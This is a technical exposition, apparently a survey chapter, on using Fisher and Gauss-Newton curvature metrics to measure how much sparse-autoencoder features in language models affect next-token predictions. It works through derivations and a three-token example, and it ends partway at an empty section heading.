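# Fisher and Gauss-Newton metrics as measures of which features matter to a language model's predictions

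## Features, predictions and the problem of measuring importance

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it produces large internal vectors. Researchers have found many directions in these vectors that correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical role. Fisher and Gauss-Newton metrics measure how much such a direction matters to the prediction. They come from statistics and the theory of neural-network training, and are based on how far the predicted probabilities move when the internal vector changes slightly.

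### From text to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture as a series of additions to a running total. The text first becomes tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token becomes a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (a small neural network), which works on each position separately. Each layer reads the current vectors through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

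After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score z_k for each token k in the vocabulary. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and the vocabulary 256,000 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into the next-token distribution p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, whatever they were before. This changes the prediction a lot if the token had probability 0.5, but hardly at all if it had probability one in a billion.

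Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream vector before each layer uses it. In a real model, the effect of adding something to the residual stream therefore depends on what is already there.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction d_i in the space of activations together with a number a_i, its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present on a given input. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that the vector at a given position is roughly the sum of a_i d_i over the active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out this hypothesis and surveys what follows if a model has more features than dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features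 must overlap with others. This overlap is called superposition.

Superposition works because few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −1/2. Setting negative readings to zero removes the false ones, so the plane can represent all three features without error. If all three are active with equal strength, their contributions cancel, and no method can distinguish this from all three being inactive.

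As a result, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so the feature directions have to be estimated. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) provide a short primer on it in *Position*. An encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error and keeps the list sparse by either penalising the sum of the activations or keeping only the K largest. The resulting feature dictionaries are large, with up to 1,048,576 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

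Researchers label features afterwards, typically by showing another language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and asking it what concept the first group shares. They then check how well the description predicts the feature's activations.

None of this uses the output of the model under study. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that standard autoencoders minimise Euclidean distance between activation vectors, although some directions in activation space have locally indistinguishable effects on the model's predictions.

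### Measuring a change in the prediction

To measure how much a feature matters, we need to measure how far a prediction has moved. The standard measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. If p is the original distribution and q the changed one, the divergence is the average of ln(p_k/q_k) over tokens k drawn from p, in units called nats. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a change moves these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 nats. A change twice as large, to 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.087 nats, a little over four times as much. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, and the metric depends on this property.

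The most direct way to apply the measure is to ablate a feature, which means removing it, running the rest of the model, and comparing the predictions with and without it. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts a_i d_i from the residual stream at every token position, which leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Other researchers replace the feature's activation with its average or with its value on another text, and the choice of method can change the result.

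Ablation requires another run through the later layers for each feature and each input. This is practical for a handful of features but much less so for combinations, since an autoencoder with 70 active features at a token position has about 2,400 pairs to test.

A method that takes less computation uses the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. It has one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension of the residual stream. Multiplying it by d_i gives the rate at which each logit changes as a small amount of feature i is added. This linear approximation is exact only for infinitesimal changes, because it treats the rest of the network as linear.

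Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, call a direction causally inert if the Jacobian sends it to zero, so that no logit changes. This test is too strict for judging which directions matter to predictions, because a direction that raises every logit by the same amount is not inert by this definition but leaves the prediction unchanged. The Jacobian alone therefore can't determine which features matter, since it gives the changes in the logits without weighting them by how much each one affects the prediction.

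### Why size and readability are poor guides

Suppose a model has a strong feature for "this text is in English", and its only effect on the output is to lower the logits of a few thousand Thai-script tokens by 5. In the middle of an English sentence, those tokens have a total probability of, say, one in a million. Removing the feature raises that to about 1.5 in ten thousand, and the divergence between the output distributions with and without the feature is 0.00014 nats.

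Suppose a weakly active feature moves a single logit by 0.5, a tenth as far as the English feature moves its logits, and that token has a probability of 0.5. Removing the weak feature changes the prediction by 0.031 nats, about two hundred times as much as removing the English feature does. Yet the English feature would rank first by activation, would probably explain much of the variance, and would be easy to label from its examples. The same change to the same logits could matter a great deal at a point where the text might switch to Thai.

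*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports a similar case in a real model, GPT-2 small. The experiment used the direction along which the activations before layer 10 vary most. At every position except the first, it replaced the component in this direction with one from a different text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the smallest among the 30 directions with the highest variance. Yet an autoencoder trained on reconstruction had 593 features in a cluster that pointed away from this direction, while an autoencoder also trained to keep the model's output unchanged had two.

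This case is somewhat special because the direction is almost exactly that of the huge outlier activations at the first token position. Those activations presumably supply much of the variance, and the experiment left them in place. The experiment therefore shows only that the ordinary values along this direction hardly affect the output.

Braun and colleagues also make a broader comparison at layer 6. An autoencoder trained for reconstruction needed about 69 active features per token to keep the rise in the model's loss to 0.145. One trained directly to keep the output distribution unchanged needed about 28 for practically the same loss. Part of this gain may come from the second autoencoder's output taking a different path through the later layers than the original activations do. But the gain is hard to explain unless training for reconstruction favors many features that contribute little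 to the prediction.

Ease of interpretation is also a poor measure of how much a feature matters to the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from "the information is statistically present" to an account that predicts how the model behaves under new interventions. A good verbal description does not establish that the model uses the feature. They report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which parts of the autoencoder were frozen at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

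*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which track patterns in the text, from "output features", which push the model towards particular tokens. Features rarely score high on both measures. Those in early layers tend to be input features, while output features appear mostly in late layers. For example, a feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" and its variants has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

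To get that second number, Arad and colleagues raise the feature far above its normal range on the prompt "In my experience," and record the probability of the tokens most closely associated with the feature's own direction. The score is therefore low both for features that barely change the prediction and for features that change it in favour of other tokens. For example, when they turned the "primary" feature up high enough, the model began to repeat the word "school", an effect that the score does not count.

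Sarkar and Deka looked at the same gap across whole dictionaries. As the autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B became 64 times wider, the number of features that fired at all grew 15.6-fold, while the number above a fixed threshold of estimated effect grew 4.35-fold. They set the threshold so that 2 percent of the smallest dictionary passed, so the growth rates are much more informative than the absolute counts. Their estimate of effect is a linear approximation, and it correlated at only 0.36 with the measured effect of setting features to zero.

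Most features can affect a model's predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested 16,384 features from layer 15 of a Gemma 2 model by setting each one to zero at the position where it fired most strongly. Of these, 14,565 (89 percent) had a substantial effect on at least one generated token. Both the choice of position and the decision to count an effect on any token in the continuation made effects easier to find.

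Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on a single vocabulary item. Deleting one lowered that item's logit in 178 of 208 layer conditions. In one family of autoencoders, though, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank at least 96 percent of the time. A feature can have a detectable effect and still be nearly dispensable, so a measure of importance should be graded, computed separately for each input, and expressed in units of change to the output distribution.

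### Curvature as a measure of importance

The ingredients of such a measure are much older than language models. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher defined the information that data carry about an unknown parameter, which is large when a small change in the parameter greatly changes the probabilities of the data. C. R. Rao pointed out in 1945 that this information also defines a distance between neighbouring probability distributions. Nikolai Chentsov later proved that, up to an overall scale, it is the only such metric that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) starts from this theorem. In the 1990s Shun-ichi Amari used the metric in training with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a training step by the change in the model's distribution instead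 of the change in its parameters. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla wanted to find which weights they could delete from a trained network. They estimated the damage from deleting a weight as half its square times the curvature of the loss, so deleting a large weight could do less damage than deleting a small one if the loss curved less in its direction. Language-model researchers now use the same formula for features, with a feature's activation in place of the weight and Fisher's matrix, carried back through the Jacobian, in place of the curvature. *FishBack* (2026) identifies this matrix, the pullback Fisher metric, with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a form of curvature long used in training networks.

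To apply the idea to a language model, one has to derive the metric from the output distribution, choose among a few closely related matrices, and estimate the chosen one. Estimation is necessary because the Jacobian is so large. For Gemma-2-2B, it has about 590 million entries at a single token position. One can then use the estimate to score single features, pairs of features (whose effects may not add up), and the connections between features in different layers. The same metric can also guide the search for features and help sort them into groups. But it describes small changes, and removing a feature is often a large one, so the scores still need checking against real interventions.

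## How the metric is derived from changes in the output distribution

The derivation starts at the logits, where the KL divergence has an exact formula that is easy to expand. It then uses the Jacobian to convert the result into a measure on an earlier activation.

### A small change in the logits

Suppose an intervention adds δ_k to the logit of each token k and so turns the distribution p into p'. Under softmax, the log probability of token k is its logit minus a normalising term, ln Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the same for every token. The intervention raises that term by ln Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k). Averaging the change in log probability over p then gives the divergence exactly:

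KL(p, p') = ln Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k) − Σ_k p_k δ_k

Now let the changes be small, and write m for the average change Σ_k p_k δ_k. To second order, exp(δ_k) is 1 + δ_k + δ_k²/2, so the sum inside the logarithm is 1 + m + ½ Σ_k p_k δ_k². Since ln(1 + x) is x − x²/2 to second order, the logarithm comes to m + ½ Σ_k p_k δ_k² − ½m². The leading m cancels against the average that the formula subtracts, which leaves

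KL(p, p') ≈ ½ (Σ_k p_k δ_k² − m²) = ½ δᵀFδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry p_j p_k in row j and column k. F is the softmax Fisher matrix.

The first-order term vanishes because the divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues point out in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) that an attribution method using the first derivative of the divergence would give every input a score of zero. Any local measure of how far the prediction moves therefore has to use curvature.

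The KL divergence is not symmetric, but for small changes the divergence from p to p' nearly equals the divergence from p' to p. Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that both directions have the same second-order term and differ only from the third order on.

### Why only plausible tokens count

The expression Σ_k p_k δ_k² − m² is the variance of the logit changes over tokens drawn from p. For a small change in the logits, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is therefore approximately half this variance, in nats. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the output distribution does not change.

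The variance of a quantity is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Written out over pairs of tokens t and t', this gives

δᵀFδ = Σ_{t<t'} p_t p_t' (δ_t − δ_t')²

Each difference δ_t − δ_t' is the change in the log-odds of one token against the other. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) compares this sum with the ordinary squared length of the logit change after subtracting its average over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the squared length is the same sum with a weight of 1/V on every pair. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 33 billion pairs, and in nearly all of them both tokens are implausible. These pairs account for most of the ordinary squared length but contribute almost nothing to the Fisher sum.

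Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", which "cup" or "glass" could complete. If the model gives each a probability of one half, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε changes the output distribution by ½ε² nats. The same change to two tokens with a probability of one in a million each has an effect half a million times smaller. In ten open models, Xu found that moving the final hidden state along the directions that change the logits least affected the prediction several times as much as random changes of equal length, because the most likely tokens differ along those directions.

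Suppose the model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "cup", "glass" and "jug", with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The rows of F are then (0.25, −0.20, −0.05), (−0.20, 0.24, −0.04) and (−0.05, −0.04, 0.09). Each row sums to zero because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output distribution. The table compares three logit changes δ of equal length. Its middle columns show how much each pair of tokens contributes to the squared Fisher norm δᵀFδ, and the last column shows the total.

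| Logit change (cup, glass, jug) | Squared length | cup–glass, weight 0.20 | cup–jug, weight 0.05 | glass–jug, weight 0.04 | Squared Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| √(2/3)·(1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the quadratic formula, shifting weight from "glass" to "cup" counts about five times as much as raising "jug", although "jug" changes by more than either of the other two. The formula is accurate when the changes are a tenth of these sizes, predicting 0.00445 nats for the shift and 0.00090 for the rise, while the exact divergences are 0.00442 and 0.00093. At full size it is much less accurate, predicting 0.445 nats for the shift and 0.090 for the rise, while the exact divergences are 0.374 and 0.130.

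### From the logits back to an activation

A researcher who removes or adds a feature changes an activation h, and the logits change as a result. For a small change δh, the change in the logits is δ = J δh, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. Substituting this into the quadratic form gives

KL(p, p') ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀFJ

F has a row and a column for every token, but G, the pullback Fisher metric, has only as many as the activation has dimensions. For a single feature direction d_i, the quantity d_iᵀGd_i is the variance under p of the logit effects J d_i. The last column of the table gives this variance for three features with the logit effects shown.

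The simplest case is the final hidden state, after the last normalization, because the logits are a linear function of it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the metric for this case. The gradient of ln p_t with respect to the hidden state is w_t − w̄, where w_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t and w̄ is the average row under p. The metric is therefore the covariance of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by its probability. A direction in the final hidden state matters to the prediction if the rows of the plausible tokens differ along it.

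For earlier layers, J is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers in between. *FishBack* therefore writes the metric recursively, multiplying the next layer's metric on both sides by the Jacobian of the layer that connects them. *FishBack* and Liu and colleagues both end J at the final hidden state and put the unembedding into the inner matrix, while J here extends to the logits, but the product G is the same. The activation does not have to be at the position that makes the prediction. Liu and colleagues carry the metric back to the embedding of each earlier token in a prompt to find which words influenced the next one.

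Replacing the true change in the logits by J δh leaves the second-order expansion of the divergence unchanged, even though the layers in between are nonlinear. The true change is J δh plus a correction for this nonlinearity, and the correction is of second order in δh. In the variance of this sum, the variance of J δh is of second order, and the cross term between J δh and the correction is of third order.

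The chain rule gives the same result more formally. Let D be the divergence from the original prediction, as a function of the activation. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the curvature of D in the logits pulled back through J, plus a sum over tokens of (∂D/∂z_k) ∇²z_k, where ∇²z_k is the Hessian of logit k with respect to the activation. The slope ∂D/∂z_k equals p'_k − p_k, which is zero for every token at the unperturbed activation. The sum therefore vanishes there, and the curvature of D in the logits is F, so the Hessian is F pulled back through J, which is G. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove that the pullback is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence. The network's nonlinearity affects how far from the starting point the quadratic formula remains accurate, but not G itself.

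Picozzi checked the formula numerically on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, he predicted the divergence as ½ δhᵀGδh, then made a small change to the activation and measured the actual divergence. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The prediction has no fitted constants, so this is good evidence that the formula describes real networks for steps this small.

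### The same matrix from the curvature of the loss

Researchers who study optimisation arrive at G from a different direction. They begin with the loss that training minimises, the cross-entropy, which is −ln p_y if y is the token that actually came next. Its slope with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. Its second derivative with respect to the logits is F, whichever token occurred, because y enters the loss only through the term −z_y, and that term is linear. Carrying both back to the activation by the chain rule gives

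∇²L = JᵀFJ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

Korbit and Zanon (2026) state this split in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* for derivatives with respect to a network's weights, and the same algebra holds for an activation. The first part, which equals G, is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. Martens describes obtaining the same matrix by replacing the network with its linear approximation, which makes every ∇²z_k zero, and then taking the Hessian of the resulting function.

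The residual sum is generally not zero for the token that occurred. But if we draw the token from the model's own predicted distribution, the average of y_k is p_k, so the residual sum averages to zero. G is therefore also the average Hessian of the loss over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

This average is one of two standard definitions of Fisher information. The other averages the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a tutorial on these matrices, presents both definitions alongside the Gauss-Newton matrix.

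According to this 2025 tutorial, the curvature in the logits is the same for every token, so it doesn't need to be averaged over tokens. The gradient version does need the average, because the gradients differ between tokens. In the three-token example, the slope of the loss along the logit change (1, −1, 0) is −0.9 if the next token is "cup", 1.1 if it is "glass" and 0.1 if it is "jug". The squares are 0.81, 1.21 and 0.01, and their average under p is 0.89, the squared Fisher norm from the table. Using only the token that occurred in the data gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

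Whether the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal depends on where one divides the network from the loss. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, stress that the Gauss-Newton matrix is ambiguous until one fixes this division, because the approximation treats the network as linear and keeps only the loss's curvature. Dividing at the logits gives G. Counting the softmax as part of the network, so that the loss receives only the probability of the observed token, gives the empirical Fisher instead.

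Korbit and Zanon split the loss at another point, the margin between the observed token and all its competitors combined. Their matrix keeps the variance from changes in the observed token's logit relative to the competitors' average, and drops the variance from changes in the competitors' logits relative to each other. This made training faster at similar accuracy in their image-classification experiments, but it would be risky as a measure of features. With "cup" as the observed token, the matrix keeps 0.81 of the 0.89 variance for the change (1, −1, 0), but only 0.02 of the 0.18 for the change that raises "jug", because the other 0.16 is variance among the competitors.

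Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between G and the Hessian of the actual loss by the size of the residuals p_k − y_k, whose absolute values add up to 2(1 − p_y) for a single prediction. The gap therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right token, but F shrinks at about the same rate, so the gap can remain large relative to G. This matters for optimising the loss, but not for measuring changes in the prediction, because the target there is the Hessian of the divergence, which G equals exactly.

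The two quantities can also differ in sign. Xu gives the change in the loss exactly as the KL divergence plus Σ_k (p_k − y_k) δ_k. For a tenth of the change (1, −1, 0), the loss falls by 0.086 if the next token is "cup" and rises by 0.114 if it is "glass" or by 0.014 if it is "jug". The average change in the loss under p is 0.0044, which equals the divergence. A feature with a high score under G strongly influences the prediction but may make it worse.

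### What makes it a metric

A Riemannian metric assigns lengths and angles to small changes at every point of a space. G does this for activations. The squared length of a change is δhᵀGδh, and the inner product of two changes u and v is uᵀGv, the covariance of their effects on the logits. Because G is local, finding the distance between activations that are far apart requires adding up many short steps and recomputing G along the way. *FishBack* recomputes G this way when steering GPT-2 Small over larger distances.

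The metric's main advantage over Euclidean length is that it doesn't depend on the coordinates of the activation space. Suppose we multiply one coordinate of an activation by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten. The model computes the same function, but Euclidean lengths change, and so can any ranking of features based on them. The corresponding column of J becomes ten times smaller, which cancels the larger step, so δhᵀGδh stays the same. The same holds for every invertible linear change of coordinates.

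This property is easy to lose in practice. Some applications need the inverse of G, and since G is often close to singular, researchers add a small multiple of another matrix before inverting it. If that matrix is the identity, the result again depends partly on Euclidean length. Picozzi computed steering directions in many coordinate systems. The directions agreed to within one part in a trillion when he changed the added matrix along with the coordinates, but differed by an amount comparable to their own length when he reset it to the identity each time.

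The pullback of any metric on the output distribution is invariant under changes of activation coordinates. The reason to choose the Fisher metric in particular is Chentsov's uniqueness theorem. We can illustrate the kind of invariance the theorem requires by splitting "jug" in the three-token example into two spellings that always share its probability equally. The choice between the spellings carries no information about the context, so the split should not change a reasonable measure. The logit change that raises "jug" now has four entries, (0, 0, √2, √2), and its squared length has doubled from 2 to 4, but its squared Fisher norm is still 0.18.

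Merging tokens is different, because it can discard information. Merging can't increase the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality, but it can greatly reduce it. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) builds this inequality into its account of language models. If "cup" and "glass" are merged into a single outcome, the squared Fisher norm of the change (1, −1, 0) drops from 0.89 to about 0.001. The metric therefore measures changes in the distribution over tokens, whether or not those changes matter to a reader. A feature that determines whether the model writes "color" or "colour" can have a high score even if the meaning stays the same.

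The metric's scale is a matter of convention. For a small change δ, KL divergence gives ½ δᵀFδ, while the squared Hellinger distance, in Zhang's convention, gives ⅛ δᵀFδ. Either choice would rank features in the same order.

### Where it falls short of one

A proper metric gives every nonzero change a positive length, but G may not. Squared lengths under G are variances, so they can't be negative, but they can be zero for some nonzero changes. G is therefore positive semidefinite, and a metric that gives some nonzero changes zero length is called degenerate.

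Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, which is one source of zero directions. This limits the rank of F to V − 1, and Mabrok derives the bound min(V − 1, d) for the rank of G, where d is the number of dimensions of the activation. For Gemma-2-2B the bound is 2,304, the full dimension of the residual stream, so the vocabulary size doesn't force G to have any zero directions.

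Normalization makes the metric zero or nearly zero in some directions. The Pythia models subtract the mean from the final hidden state before the unembedding, so adding the same number to all its coordinates has no effect. Xu removes this direction before analysing the rest. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction also leaves the logits practically unchanged, since the final normalization divides by its size. Mabrok points out that zero directions are harmless if activations never move along them. If the activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, the metric only has to be positive for movements within that surface.

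F is nearly zero along many more directions. If only five tokens have appreciable probability, F is much larger than zero along only four independent directions, however large the vocabulary is.

If a direction has a squared length of zero, the divergence has no second-order term along it, but the direction can still affect the model's predictions. It can leave the logits unchanged to first order and still change them once the step is large enough for the network's curvature to matter. It may also affect the prediction at a later token position, which has its own J and F.

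G depends on the input because both p and J differ from one token position to the next. The order of two features can reverse even if their effects on the logits stay the same. If another context gave "cup", "glass" and "jug" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the change (1, −1, 0) would have a squared Fisher norm of 0.20 and the change that raises "jug" would have one of 0.32. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, these values would fall to about 0.05 and 0.02. When the model is almost certain, every small change to the logits scores low, including changes along the features that made it certain. A feature's score at one position therefore doesn't measure its importance in general, and an average over positions gives the most weight to those where the model was undecided.

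## Choosing the matrix and estimating it

Papers use the name "Fisher" for several matrices besides G. These matrices differ in which quantities one varies, which predictions one measures, and which tokens supply the gradients. Some of these choices can reverse which of two features ranks as more important, so they matter even before one considers how much compute each matrix takes.

### Weights, activations or features

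Most work on training and compression varies the model's weights. The weights are the same for every input, so researchers average the resulting matrix over a dataset. G instead describes one activation on one input.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the two approaches on Pythia-1B, an open model, as it matched nested brackets. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers, they computed the trace of the Fisher matrix for the component's weights. They also scaled the component's whole output by 1 + g and computed the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to g. Then they set each component to zero and measured the actual KL divergence.

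They followed each component across checkpoints and controlled for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. The effect of zeroing a component had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the output-scaling measure, but only 0.15 with the weight trace. Changes in the trace from one checkpoint to the next had a higher correlation, 0.51, but it fell to 0.07 once they also controlled for the output-scaling measure.

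This result comes from one model on one synthetic task, but the reason for it seems general. Scaling a component by 1 + g zeroes it when g = −1, so the derivative with respect to g measures the start of the change that removes the component. The trace sums the effects of all the ways of changing the weights, and most of those changes are very different from removing the component. For a feature, scaling the activation by 1 + g adds g·a_i d_i to the residual stream, and the second derivative with respect to g is a_i² d_iᵀGd_i.

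One can also vary the feature activations directly. Raising a_i by one unit, with the other features and the reconstruction error held fixed, moves the residual stream by d_i. So the metric on feature activations is DᵀGD, where D is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. For 16,384 features this matrix has 268 million entries, but its rank can't exceed the dimension of the residual stream. G and D determine it completely, so it is usually easier to work with G and multiply by the directions afterwards.

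### Which predictions to include

A feature can matter a great deal to a text without affecting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* shows this with a toy task. The first half of each input is random tokens, and the second half is made up of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a model has to mark which positions in the first half come right after an "A". Transformers learned to represent this mark even though it can't help predict the next token there, which is random. When the researchers blocked training gradients from later positions to earlier ones, the models failed to learn the task. A metric based only on the next token would give the mark a length of about zero at those first-half positions, even though later predictions depend on it.

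The same researchers set features of Gemma-2-2B to zero and divided the total KL divergence at later positions by the divergence at the next token. This ratio varied widely. One standard deviation on the logarithmic scale was a factor of about 5 for features related to code and other formal text, and about 3.4 for the rest. Two features with equal effects on the next token can therefore easily differ several-fold in their total effect.

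What a direction encodes is not a reliable guide to its effect on later positions. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the residual stream. Features that mostly affected later positions were, if anything, less aligned with the directions those maps used.

Let J_t be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits at position t, and let F_t be the softmax Fisher matrix there. To include later predictions, the metric sums J_tᵀF_tJ_t over the chosen positions. On a fixed text, this sum measures the effect on the predictions along that text. If continuations are instead sampled from the model, averaging the sum over them gives the metric for the KL divergence between distributions over whole continuations, by the chain rule.

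The next-token metric is suited to measuring what a feature contributes to a particular prediction. The sum over the next and later predictions is better for deciding whether a feature is dispensable. This sum should cover a fixed number of tokens, because otherwise activations early in a text score higher simply because more text follows them. Keeping the next-token term separate from the rest takes no extra work and shows which of the two determines a feature's rank.

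One also has to specify the token positions at which the activations are changed. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, use Fisher matrices to find directions that respond more to changes of meaning than to paraphrase. They measure the next-token prediction at the end of the prompt but work with an average of the activations over all token positions. As they point out, a change in this average does not determine how the activation at each position changes, so they chose to add the same vector at every position. The relevant Jacobian is then the sum of the Jacobians from all positions, and the metric includes cross terms between positions that would be absent if one scored each position separately and added the results.

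### Fisher, empirical Fisher and full Hessian

The empirical Fisher uses only the token that occurred. In the three-token example, it gives the logit change (1, −1, 0) a value of 0.81, 1.21 or 0.01, depending on which token occurred, while the average under p is 0.89. For the change that raises the logit of "jug" by √2, the values are 0.02, 0.02 and 1.62, and the average is 0.18. So if "jug" occurred, the empirical Fisher would rank the second change far above the first, although the second change's true value is about a fifth of the first's.

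The problem is worse when the model is confident. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the true value for (1, −1, 0) is 0.049. The empirical value is 0.0009 if "cup" occurs, about 50 times too low, and 3.88 if "glass" occurs, about 80 times too high. On a text the model has memorised, the likely token occurs nearly every time, so the empirical value would be far too low even when averaged over many positions.

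Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture second-order information, even though its name and formula resemble those of the true Fisher. It approaches the true Fisher if the model's predicted probabilities match the data distribution and there is enough data. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice, and show that using the empirical Fisher instead can badly distort optimisation steps even on simple problems.

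A base model is usually fairly well calibrated on text like its training data, so the empirical Fisher averaged over many thousands of positions in such text may come close to the true Fisher. An instruction-tuned model's probabilities need not match the frequencies in ordinary text. Selecting positions by their next token also breaks the match between probabilities and observed frequencies. Ji and colleagues, for instance, scored only positions where the next token was a closing bracket. An opening bracket was also legal at most of these positions, and openers accounted for 77 percent of the model's errors, so the observed tokens would misrepresent the model's predictions. They avoided the problem by measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. For a score at a single position, the empirical Fisher is never an adequate substitute for the true Fisher.

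Papers on model compression often call the empirical version simply "Fisher information". In *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022) weight each parameter by its average squared loss gradient on the training data. They introduce this as an empirical estimate but name their method "True Fisher Weighted SVD". The word "true" distinguishes the method from an earlier one that gave every weight in a matrix row the same importance, and doesn't refer to the true Fisher.

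The estimate helped them shrink BERT, an older language model, from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. Before any retraining, the weighted method averaged 66.9 on a set of language tasks, compared with 42.9 for ordinary low-rank compression. They did not compare the estimate with the true Fisher, which they describe as generally intractable. However, most of their tasks have only two or three labels, so averaging over the labels would take two or three backward passes per example.

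The full Hessian of the loss is G plus the residual sum, so it depends on the observed token and can be negative. For example, in a model with two tokens whose logit difference is x², where x is the activation, both tokens have probability 0.5 at x = 0. The Hessian there is −1 if one token occurs and +1 if the other does. G is zero because the logit difference doesn't change to first order in x.

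Negative eigenvalues also cause trouble when one has to invert the matrix. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how further training would change a model if one training example were left out. If the method uses the full Hessian, it has to add the identity multiplied by a number larger than the magnitude of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. Otherwise, the quadratic problem it solves has no proper minimum.

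One can avoid negative values by differentiating the KL divergence from the model's own predictions instead of the loss, because the KL divergence's Hessian at the starting point is G.

### Scoring directions with forward passes

To score one direction exactly, one can proceed as follows.

1. Run the model and record p.
2. Compute the feature's effects on the logits, u = Jd_i, which is a Jacobian-vector product.
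3. Take the variance of u over tokens drawn from p, which equals d_iᵀGd_i.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the derivative alongside the ordinary computation and gives u in one pass. *FishBack* uses a finite difference instead, because forward mode conflicts with the fused attention and normalization code that large models run on. It adds a small multiple of the direction to the activation in one run, subtracts the same multiple in a second, and divides the difference between the outputs by twice the step. Both runs can start at the activation's layer, so they are partial forward passes. Storing u for each active feature also gives the inner product of any two features without further passes.

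Some methods need the product Gv for a vector v instead of a single number. After computing u = Jv, we get Fu by subtracting the average of u under p from each entry and multiplying each result by that token's probability. A backward pass then multiplies Fu by Jᵀ. This takes two partial forward passes and one backward pass, without storing J or G in memory.

### Sampling tokens from the model

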